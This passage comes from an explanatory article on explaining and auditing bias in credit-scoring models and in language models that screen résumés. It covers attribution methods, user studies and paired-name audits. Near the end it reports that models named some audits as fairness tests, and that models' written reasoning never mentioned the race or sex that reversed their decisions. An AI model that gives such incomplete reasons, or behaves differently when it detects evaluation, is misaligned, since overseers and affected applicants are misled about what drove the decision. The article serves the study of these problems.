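with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 10, and approves everyone who scores at least 18. Group A makes up 80 percent of applicants and averages 5 for income and 4 for credit history. Group B averages 5 and 2. Across all applicants, income therefore averages 5, credit history averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and the score averages 20.8. The model has no information about group membership. Suppose also that income is unrelated to group or credit history.

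Two applicants, one from each group, each have an income of 5 and a credit history of 2. Both score 16, and the lender refuses both.

Shapley values are one way to explain this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The calculation starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and attributes to each input the change in the expected score at the moment it appears. That change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the calculation averages over all possible orders. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

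φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the attribution for input j, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average score of people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

For the two refused applicants, the expected score starts at 20.8. Revealing an income of 5 doesn't change it, because 5 is the average. Revealing a credit history of 2 lowers it to 16. The opposite order gives the same result, so income gets 0 and credit history gets −4.8. When the score is linear and the inputs are unrelated, each contribution can be calculated directly as the input's weight times its difference from the average, which for credit history is 3 × (2 − 3.6) = −4.8.

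The order does matter when inputs interact. Suppose a different lender gives 12 points to applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, and no points to anyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady job, half have a clean record, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 3. One applicant has a steady job but no clean record. If the job comes first, the expected score rises from 3 to 6 and then falls to 0, so the job gets +3 and the record gets −6. If the record comes first, the expected score falls from 3 to 0 and stays there, so the record gets −3 and the job gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, the job gets +1.5 and the record gets −4.5. These values add up to −3, the difference between this applicant's score and the average, as Shapley values always do. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so software such as SHAP, which Lundberg and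 Lee introduced in 2017, usually estimates the values.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one fitted around a single applicant. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and the formula's weights serve as the explanation. Because the lender's score is already linear, LIME in its simplest form would return 2 for income and 3 for credit history for both applicants. With a more irregular model, the weights would depend on how wide a range around the applicant the developer chose. LIME's weights measure how much the score would move if an input changed, whereas a Shapley value measures how far an input has moved this applicant's score from the average.

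A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. Software finds this change by searching for the nearest set of inputs that the model would approve. Both applicants are 2 points short, so each needs one more point of income or two-thirds of a point of credit history. Which of these is nearer depends on how the developer measures distance. A sensible search excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for someone who wants a loan, but lenders don't have to provide it.

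### Which reason the applicant gets

The commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. One is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. This method uses the same arithmetic that gave −4.8, so both notices would list credit history.

A second accepted method, also named in the CFPB's commentary, compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 6 for income and 2 for credit history, which gives them exactly 18. Compared with them, the two refused applicants lost 2 points on income and none on credit history, so the lender would list income. Neither notice would mention credit history, the only input on which the two groups differ, even though the model and the refusals are the same. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, warns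 that attributions depend on a comparison group that most practitioners never specify.

Correlated inputs can also change the top reason for a refusal. Suppose the lender replaces credit history with three nearly identical inputs that have a weight of 1 each. The scores hardly change. An applicant with an income of 4 and a credit history of 2 used to lose 4.8 points for credit history and 2 for income. Now the applicant loses about 1.6 points for each of the three inputs, so income becomes the top reason. A lender can prevent this by adding together the points lost for related inputs before ranking the reasons, but it has to know which inputs are related.

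Deciding what to assume about the inputs not yet revealed is harder. Popoola and Sheppard's formula averages over real people who share the revealed values. Suppose an analyst adds group membership as an input with a weight of zero, so that it cannot affect anyone's score. Knowing that an applicant belongs to group B still lowers the expected score from 20.8 to 16, because B's credit histories are worse on average. The applicant from B then gets −2.4 for group membership and −2.4 for credit history, while the applicant from A gets +0.6 and −5.4.

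Many tools avoid this by filling in the unrevealed inputs with values drawn at random from the whole population, whether or not they fit the revealed ones. Group membership then gets 0 and credit history −4.8 for both applicants. But the software may test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old mortgage.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first could alert an auditor that credit history carries information about group membership. The second shows how the model uses its inputs, and it suits refusal notices better because lenders may list only factors the system scored.

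### Testing the tools

If explanations of the same refusal can differ this much, a lender needs a way to check its own. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of explanation tools by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. The researchers built four credit card models using a large credit bureau's records on a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression with just over forty inputs, and the most complex was a neural network with several hundred. Seven companies applied their commercial tools to these models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. Four of the companies also contributed their own models.

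The researchers judged the tools by three standards. Fidelity was whether a tool reliably identified inputs connected to the model's prediction. Consistency was the degree to which different tools identified the same inputs. Usability was whether the information helped someone do a particular job, such as advising a refused applicant on how to get approved.

An analyst can test fidelity even when nobody knows the right explanation. The analyst changes the inputs that a tool has picked out and checks whether the prediction moves more than it does when inputs picked at random are changed.

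Some tools reliably identified important inputs, even for the complex models, though no tool was best at every task. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that lenders have to choose a tool to suit the model and purpose. These results partly resolve the doubt in the CFPB's 2022 footnote, since lenders can validate some approximations of complex models. However, the credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of some inputs, so the companies couldn't use everything they knew about lending.

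These tests assume the lender wants accurate explanations. Popoola and Sheppard's survey covers several demonstrations that explanations can look fair when the model is unfair.

### What neither applicant can see

Suppose the two refused applicants receive accurate notices that both list credit history. The applicant from A has an unusually poor credit history for that group, while the applicant from B has an average one for theirs. Neither notice includes this comparison with the group. Group A's average score is 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22, and group B's is 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16, so the average member of B scores 6 points lower than the average member of A and falls below the cutoff.

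Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The lender then approves about 84 percent of A and 31 percent of B. The impact ratio is 0.37, less than half of what the four-fifths rule requires. Better explanations would not help the applicants discover this disparity. A Shapley value would add −4.8 to the words "credit history", and a counterfactual would add advice on how to pass, but both applicants would still receive the same explanation. If the applicant from B asked whether the lender would have approved an otherwise identical member of A, the lender could truthfully say no.

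The lender can find the gap if it knows each applicant's group, or can estimate it. FinRegLab reports that compliance teams use actual or estimated demographic data for this kind of test. Attributions then become much more useful, because the lender can average them within each group:

| | Average in group A | Average in group B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution for income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
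| Attribution for credit history | +1.2 | −4.8 | 6 |
| Score | 22 | 16 | 6 |

All 6 points come from credit history. This method works for complicated models too. Each person's Shapley values add up to the difference between that person's score and the overall average, so the differences between the groups' average values for each input add up to the gap in their average scores. A lender with hundreds of inputs could rank them by how much they contribute to that gap. The ranking wouldn't fully explain the gap in approvals, which also depends on how many people are close to the cutoff.

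The table doesn't show whether the lender is justified in using credit history. Perhaps applicants with a credit history of 2 default more often, in both groups equally, and the lender has no better information. Or perhaps many people in group B pay their rent on time but the credit bureau doesn't record it, so a member of B with a credit history of 2 is as likely to repay as a member of A with a 4. The second possibility would be a strong sign of unjustified harm. But the inputs and weights are the same in both cases, so the attributions are too. Telling the cases apart would require repayment records, which the lender doesn't have for people it refused.

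Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They say fairness depends on what causes what in the world, which no one can determine from data on inputs and scores without further assumptions.

The table also doesn't show whether another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. Lenders have traditionally dropped or adjusted the inputs that contribute most to a disparity. When FinRegLab tried this, the models became less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated methods that generated many alternative models found some with smaller disparities and less loss of accuracy. FinRegLab suggests this is probably because the automated methods take more inputs into account. In the two-input example, dropping credit history would close the gap completely, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, others would carry much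 of the same information.

The lender would have to answer both questions to pass the second and third steps of the legal test for disparate impact. The attributions help the lender identify which input to ask about.

### Models that people can read

Some researchers think lenders and courts should replace complex models with interpretable ones instead of trying to explain them. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a points system or a short list of rules, so it needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. The explanation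 must therefore be wrong for some people, and those people have no way to tell.

Rudin argued that simple models often predict almost as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as in lending. Her main example was a model that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no rearrest for everyone else. A defendant could check every fact it uses, and a judge could see immediately that it uses sex, which a feature attribution might not have shown.

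In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett apply the argument to criminal justice. They would require the government to justify any model that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully examine. Consumer lending is already closer to this ideal. According to *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, scorecards and similar models remain the default there because regulators can check them line by line.

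Rudin's case seems very strong where lenders must give reasons for a refusal, because a lender with a readable model can state its reasons exactly and has no approximation to validate. The case is weaker for disparate impact. The lender's formula in the example, 2 × income + 3 × credit history, is about as readable as a model can be. If the lender published it, both applicants could work out their own scores, but they still wouldn't know the average credit history of each group, or why credit history should count for more than income.

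Selbst and Barocas described this limit in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow but can't make sense of. Making a model readable solves only the first problem. For example, the age of an applicant's car may predict repayment well, and everyone may understand how the model uses it, yet nobody may be able to say why it predicts repayment or whether it is a fair basis for refusing a loan.

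Restricting models to rules that seem sensible wouldn't solve this either. Most people would accept credit history without question, even if the bureau's records were missing years of rent payments. They might also reject an unfamiliar input that would have helped reliable people with little credit history. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why. The lender in the example would have to write down why credit history has a weight of 3, what evidence it has that credit history predicts repayment in both groups, and which other models it tried.

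## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice discrimination

Even a truthful explanation reveals discrimination only if the reader recognises that something is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing people the output of a discriminatory model, with or without an explanation, and asking whether the model is fair. Some also had participants make the decisions themselves, because people who recognise that a model is unfair may still follow its advice.

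### When the explanation names race

Explanations help most when the model has race as an input. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 US online workers to judge predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained a simple model on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs. Some participants saw this model's predictions, and others saw predictions from a second version trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. Both versions were about 67 percent accurate.

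Each participant judged six defendants and saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- An influence explanation listed the inputs with plus and minus signs for how strongly each one counted in the model.
- A demographic explanation gave the percentage of past defendants in each category, such as each age band or race, who had the predicted outcome.
- A sensitivity explanation listed counterfactuals, the changes that would have reversed the prediction.
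- A case-based explanation reported how many past defendants with identical details had the predicted outcome.

For two of the six defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the original model's prediction. Dodge and colleagues call this disparate impact, but in legal terms it is closer to disparate treatment, because the model used race itself.

To measure whether people noticed, the researchers asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. Participants rated the original model lower than the adjusted one, and rated predictions lower when they depended on race. Sensitivity and case-based explanations, which deal with one defendant at a time, showed the difference between defendants more clearly than the two kinds that describe the model in general. Sensitivity explanations were the most effective, since they stated outright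 that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

That last result became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for participants' existing opinions. The third of participants who thought it was fair to use race in such predictions, or had no view, rated the original model no lower than the adjusted one. The explanation gave everyone the same fact, but only people who already objected to using race treated it as a reason to call the prediction unfair.

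A low rating did not always mean that a participant had noticed discrimination. Case-based explanations tended to get the lowest ratings overall, partly because participants thought a couple of dozen similar defendants were too few to justify a prediction. The experiment also did not test whether the software affected participants' decisions, because they made their own predictions before seeing the software's and never revised them.

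### When it names a university instead

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a model that used gender with one that used a proxy for it, and recorded people's decisions as well as their opinions. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had repaid on time. One model had gender as an input. The other instead had the borrower's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Both models learned to favour men.

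The analysis covered 350 online participants. Each looked at ten loan applicants, one at a time. For each applicant, they saw the model's prediction, five ordinary details such as the size of the loan, and either gender or university. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each detail had raised or lowered the applicant's chances. Participants then predicted whether the applicant would repay on time, and the researchers treated a yes as an approval. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how fair the system was across genders, and could tick unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it.

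The researchers then told all participants that the model had approved 60 percent of the men but 40 percent of the women, and so had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the university group also saw a chart showing which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone judged ten more applicants afterward.

The table shows how each change affected the fairness rating, the share of participants who cited unfairness, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's in the participants' own decisions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

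| Change | Fairness rating | Citing unfairness | Approval ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation added, gender model | −0.89* | +33 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanation added, university model | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10* |
| Bias and colleges disclosed, university model, no explanation | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 |
| Bias and colleges disclosed, university model, with explanation | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* |
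| Explanation and both disclosures, compared with none of them, university model | −0.46* | +15 points* | +0.03 |

When the chart listed gender, many more people recognised that the model was unfair, but their decisions became less fair. Their approval rate for women fell by 13 percentage points, while the rate for men hardly changed. When the chart listed a university, people did not notice the unfairness and still approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's in every condition.

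The explanations also made participants' decisions slightly more accurate, by 4 percentage points with the gender model and 2 with the university model. However, the researchers estimated accuracy from records into which they had deliberately built bias against women, so participants who adopted the model's bias were more often counted as correct.

### Why proxies are harder to spot

Participants' written comments help explain the difference between the two models. People who saw gender in the chart already had a rule for dealing with it, and many wrote that gender should not decide the outcome. No such rule exists for universities, which people can also consider for reasons unrelated to gender. When the chart showed a women's college counting against an applicant, participants mistook the model's bias for information about the college and wrote that she "didn't go to a good college".

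To object, a participant would have had to know that the college was for women and suspect that the model marked down women's colleges in general. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but could not tell from the charts whether any had occurred.

The 2025 paper *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* formally defines an explanation as a factor in proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected characteristic but the real people it applies to all share that characteristic. In its credit example, a man named Yahya is rated a good risk for reasons that apply only to men. A reader cannot discover this from Yahya's explanation alone, because the test requires data on everyone else. The definition is also strict, so an explanation that applied to 99 men and one woman would not count as a factor in proxy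 discrimination.

Participants in the loan experiment could not have found the bias by counting approvals either. Each saw the model approve three of five men and two of five women, a gap that could easily be due to chance (z ≈ 0.6).

People can also miss a pattern that is far too strong to be luck. In a hiring experiment reported in *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), people chose between pairs of candidates with help from what was described as an AI assistant. Fourteen of the 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman. In all fourteen, the assistant recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others. Random recommendations would favour one gender every time only once in about 8,000 attempts. Of the 294 people in the analysis, eight reported any systematic bias. The question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool, so others may have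 noticed the bias without mentioning it. But 51 people offered theories about how the tool worked, such as a preference for education or for the candidate on the left.

About half of the participants also saw counterfactual explanations, for instance that the rejected candidate would have won with better education. These explanations were false, since gender decided every mixed pair, but they sounded reasonable because the rejected candidate was weaker on the quality named. They did not significantly change how often people followed the assistant.

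The explanations did seem to affect what people chose later, without help. People who had seen no explanations moved towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations moved away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people react against the assistant. The result comes from only 130 people split into four groups, so it needs repeating. The effect would also be only partly good, because favouring the other gender is also unfair.

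### Telling people about the bias

The best evidence for explanations is in the fourth row of the loan table. The participants in that row had explanations from the start, and then learned both that the model was biased and which colleges were mostly women's. They became much more likely to call the model unfair, and their approval rate for women rose by 10 percentage points. People who received the same disclosures without explanations also recognised the unfairness, but their decisions did not clearly improve. This is probably because knowing that a model is biased isn't enough to identify which of its predictions to overturn, whereas the bar chart showed where a women's college had lowered an applicant's score.

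The benefit looks smaller in the bottom row, which compares people who had the explanation and both disclosures with people who had none of them. Recognition improved, but the approval ratio was about the same. The disclosures had mostly offset the harm done by the explanations. Some participants could not remember which colleges were which. Another participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

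The disclosures also gave people the results of the hardest part of the work. Someone first had to compare the model's approvals by gender and find out which universities carried information about gender. In practice this would be an outcome audit followed by a search for proxies. The experiment supports giving explanations to people who already have audit results, but offers much less support for using explanations instead of an audit.

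Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested an explanation that itself disclosed bias. It was a chart showing how biased an AI was between ethnic groups and how much each input contributed to the bias. Forty-eight US adults, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people whose details came from an altered version of the COMPAS data, in which criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and charts, in varying order.

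The researchers then calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The average gap was 27 percentage points without help, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and the charts. The gaps between men and women shrank in much the same way. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent.

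The number of decisions could explain these figures. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time, whatever the candidate's race, will still do better on one group by luck, and this gap shrinks as decisions accumulate. It would average about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the study are no larger. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they could account for the entire improvement.

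Participants' decisions to deny parole did become more reliable. The share of people denied parole who had in fact reoffended rose from 45 to 63 percent, which is some evidence that the charts made participants more careful. But the recommendations and charts were both artificial, and random numbers determined how biased each chart made the AI look. The study could therefore test only how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether they would find real bias.

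### More material, more trust

Developers often present a prediction with accuracy figures, graphs and comparable cases. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how such additions affect people's opinion of a model that nobody should accept. "Trust junk" is material that makes a model more convincing without helping people assess it.

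The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must take before they can practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 percent accurate because most people in the data passed. A model that predicted everyone would pass would have been 94.8 percent accurate, so the discrimination made the predictions worse. Participants did not see that comparison.

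The 83 online participants each reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass the exam. One group saw the candidate's details, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Another group also saw accuracy statistics. The group with the most material saw all of this, plus graphs comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was correct, but the profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to conceal that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

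Correll and colleagues used ratings on a seven-point scale and written comments to measure whether people noticed the discrimination. A larger share of participants called the model fair in the two groups with additional material than in the group with the least. The average rating for fairness by race was 3.9 in the group with the least material and 4.8 in each of the others. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences for gender, general bias and ethics were not. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people raised a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule.

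People with the most material also made worse decisions. They agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for everyone else. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent. The researchers did not report separate results for Black men, so the size of the racial gap in participants' own decisions is unknown.

These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people. The experiment also provides little evidence about honest feature attributions, because the researchers deliberately left out any measure of which inputs mattered. An accurate measure would have listed only race and gender, and the loan experiment suggests that many people would then have noticed the discrimination. But a company that wants its product to look good can leave out the same information without stating anything false.

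A much larger trial found that accurate information about a model's reasoning can also make people less likely to challenge its mistakes. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 8,860 adults to different explanations of credit decisions. The trial was about mistakes in general, not discrimination. In one case, the algorithm had wrongly rejected an applicant because it ignored an income of £280,000. Among people who saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, 51 percent challenged the decision. This fell to 40 percent among those who saw which inputs the algorithm used and how important each was, and to 31 percent among those who saw the most detailed explanation, which included the exact rule.

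The explanations that described the algorithm's reasoning made people more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Two of them also made people slightly better at spotting wrong data about the applicant. The researchers hypothesize that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it was sound. If so, such explanations are poorly suited to revealing disparate impact, where the rule itself is the problem.

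### Would professionals do better?

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public who received a small payment to work through invented cases. They had no training in discrimination law, no responsibility for the outcome and no way to ask for more data. Professionals, who may have all three, might do better, though the evidence so far is not encouraging.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent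 discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Recruiters did somewhat better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 by themselves and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. The recruiters corrected part of the AI's bias, but the result was still slightly less fair than their manual searches without recommendations, which scored 0.813.

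Both studies tested human oversight rather than explanations, so they don't show whether a good explanation would have helped. None of the experiments recruited auditors, regulators or judges, and none gave participants attributions averaged by group, like those in the lending example. The charts in the parole experiment were the closest to this, but their numbers were random.

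## Testing language models that score résumés

An auditor can look for discrimination with a paired-profile test, which doesn't rely on anyone's sense of fairness. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name. If one group keeps getting better answers, the sign must be the reason. The method works well on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text, and employers now use them to screen résumés.

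### From housing testers to language models

The method has a long history in housing, where Black and white testers posed as people looking for a home and compared the answers they got. Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in *Havens Realty* (1982) that a tester who received false information about vacancies could sue, even if the tester never meant to rent.

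Bertrand and Mullainathan published the best-known hiring experiment of this kind in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a study published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a smaller gap of about 2 percentage points.

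Researchers who sent résumés to employers had to vary more than the name, because employers would become suspicious if they received the same résumé under two names. A language model keeps no memory of the previous application unless someone supplies it, so researchers can submit both versions separately, with the same instructions, and repeat this for thousands of résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. Each model had to answer yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview.

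Only the pairs that get different answers affect the result. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the white-named applicant alone got a yes in 953 pairs, and the Black-named applicant alone in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

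z = (|953 − 443| − 1) / √1,396 ≈ 13.6

This is far beyond the conventional threshold of 2. But the four pairs from each posting are not independent, so the researchers also recalculated the gap 2,000 times on random samples of whole postings. This gave a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Pairing makes the test precise because differences between résumés cancel out. If the white-named and Black-named résumés had been unrelated, and the model had accepted half of them, the uncertainty would have been about three times as large. A Wharton School team had this problem when it tested eleven models. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, the impact ratios were too imprecise to support firm conclusions, but when the team changed only names and pronouns, the models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher.

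### What 361,000 résumés showed

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b.

The researchers made the résumés by randomly combining realistic work histories, education and skills for twenty entry-level jobs, then gave each one a random name that suggested a race and sex. The résumés were not identical pairs, but the sample was so large that every group had about the same average qualifications. A difference in average scores must therefore come from the names.

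An, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed results in a version of the paper that covers only GPT-3.5. The table compares each group with white men. The last column shows the comparison if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants.

| Group | Difference in average score | Difference in chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
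| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

A gap of a third of a point in average score matters because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five. If 6 percent of Black men score five points lower, their average falls by 0.3 points, and those who drop from 80 to 75 fall below a cutoff of 80 and lose the job.

An auditor who looked only at race would have found that Black applicants as a whole scored just 0.07 points below white applicants, because the model's higher scores for Black women nearly offset its lower scores for Black men. The four-fifths rule would also have missed the problem. If white men are accepted 35 percent of the time, the rates are 33.6 percent for Black men and 36.7 percent for Black women, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.92, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

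All five models in the published study scored women higher than men, and the gaps in the chance of acceptance were about 1 to 3 percentage points. The number of models that penalised Black men is less clear. The abstract gives the number as "many", while the researchers' own summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives it as "most" in one place and all five in another.

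### Newer models

Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap had changed direction since 2023. GPT-3.5 was the only one of their fourteen models that clearly favoured white applicants. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. The table gives results for six of the models. A positive number means the model accepted more white applicants or more men, and an asterisk marks gaps that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models.

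| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought some of them back to it. That may be right, but their evidence for how models behaved before that training comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, and An and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The two teams used different résumés and instructions, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no. OpenAI also released several versions of GPT-3.5. Any of these differences might have reversed the result.

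In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested how much the form of the question affects the results, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. The racial gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race the researchers measured.

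When four identical résumés with different names appeared side by side, the models always ranked them equally. When asked later what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also tied résumés that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. The researchers therefore relied on groups of applicants with different qualifications, which the models rarely described as a test unless the question suggested it. These groups showed no racial gap in hiring either.

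Tests of salary estimates had a different result, at least for older models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 realistic résumés and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate what each applicant should earn. In every model, the average estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for men. Much of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

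### Adding a realistic employer

The newest models' good results come from tests with short, plain instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* why such tests may be too easy. They first gave models simple instructions to screen applicants, including a warning not to discriminate, and found hardly any gap by race or sex. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

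Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black applicants and women. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta, the gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the instructions also restricted interviews to the top 10 percent of candidates. Removing Meta's statements about diversity, which the researchers had suspected were the cause, made little difference.

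Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2025 and earlier, so these figures may not apply to the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal instructions and turned off the models' reasoning where they could, a setup much like the simple one in which Karvonen and Marks had also found little discrimination. An employer who wants to know whether a current model discriminates should test it with the employer's own instructions and job descriptions.

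### The reasons a model writes

The reasons given for a credit score can come from the same arithmetic as the score itself, but a language model generates its reasons as more text, which may not match what determined its decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence it.

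Karvonen and Marks found incomplete explanations. They searched the written reasoning of models whose decisions showed a clear gap, first for keywords and then with the help of another language model, and found no mention of race or sex. They then examined a case in which Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black applicants and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. In the 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's race or sex had reversed the decision, the reasoning again never mentioned either one, so someone reading the explanations one at a time would have seen only ordinary comments about qualifications.

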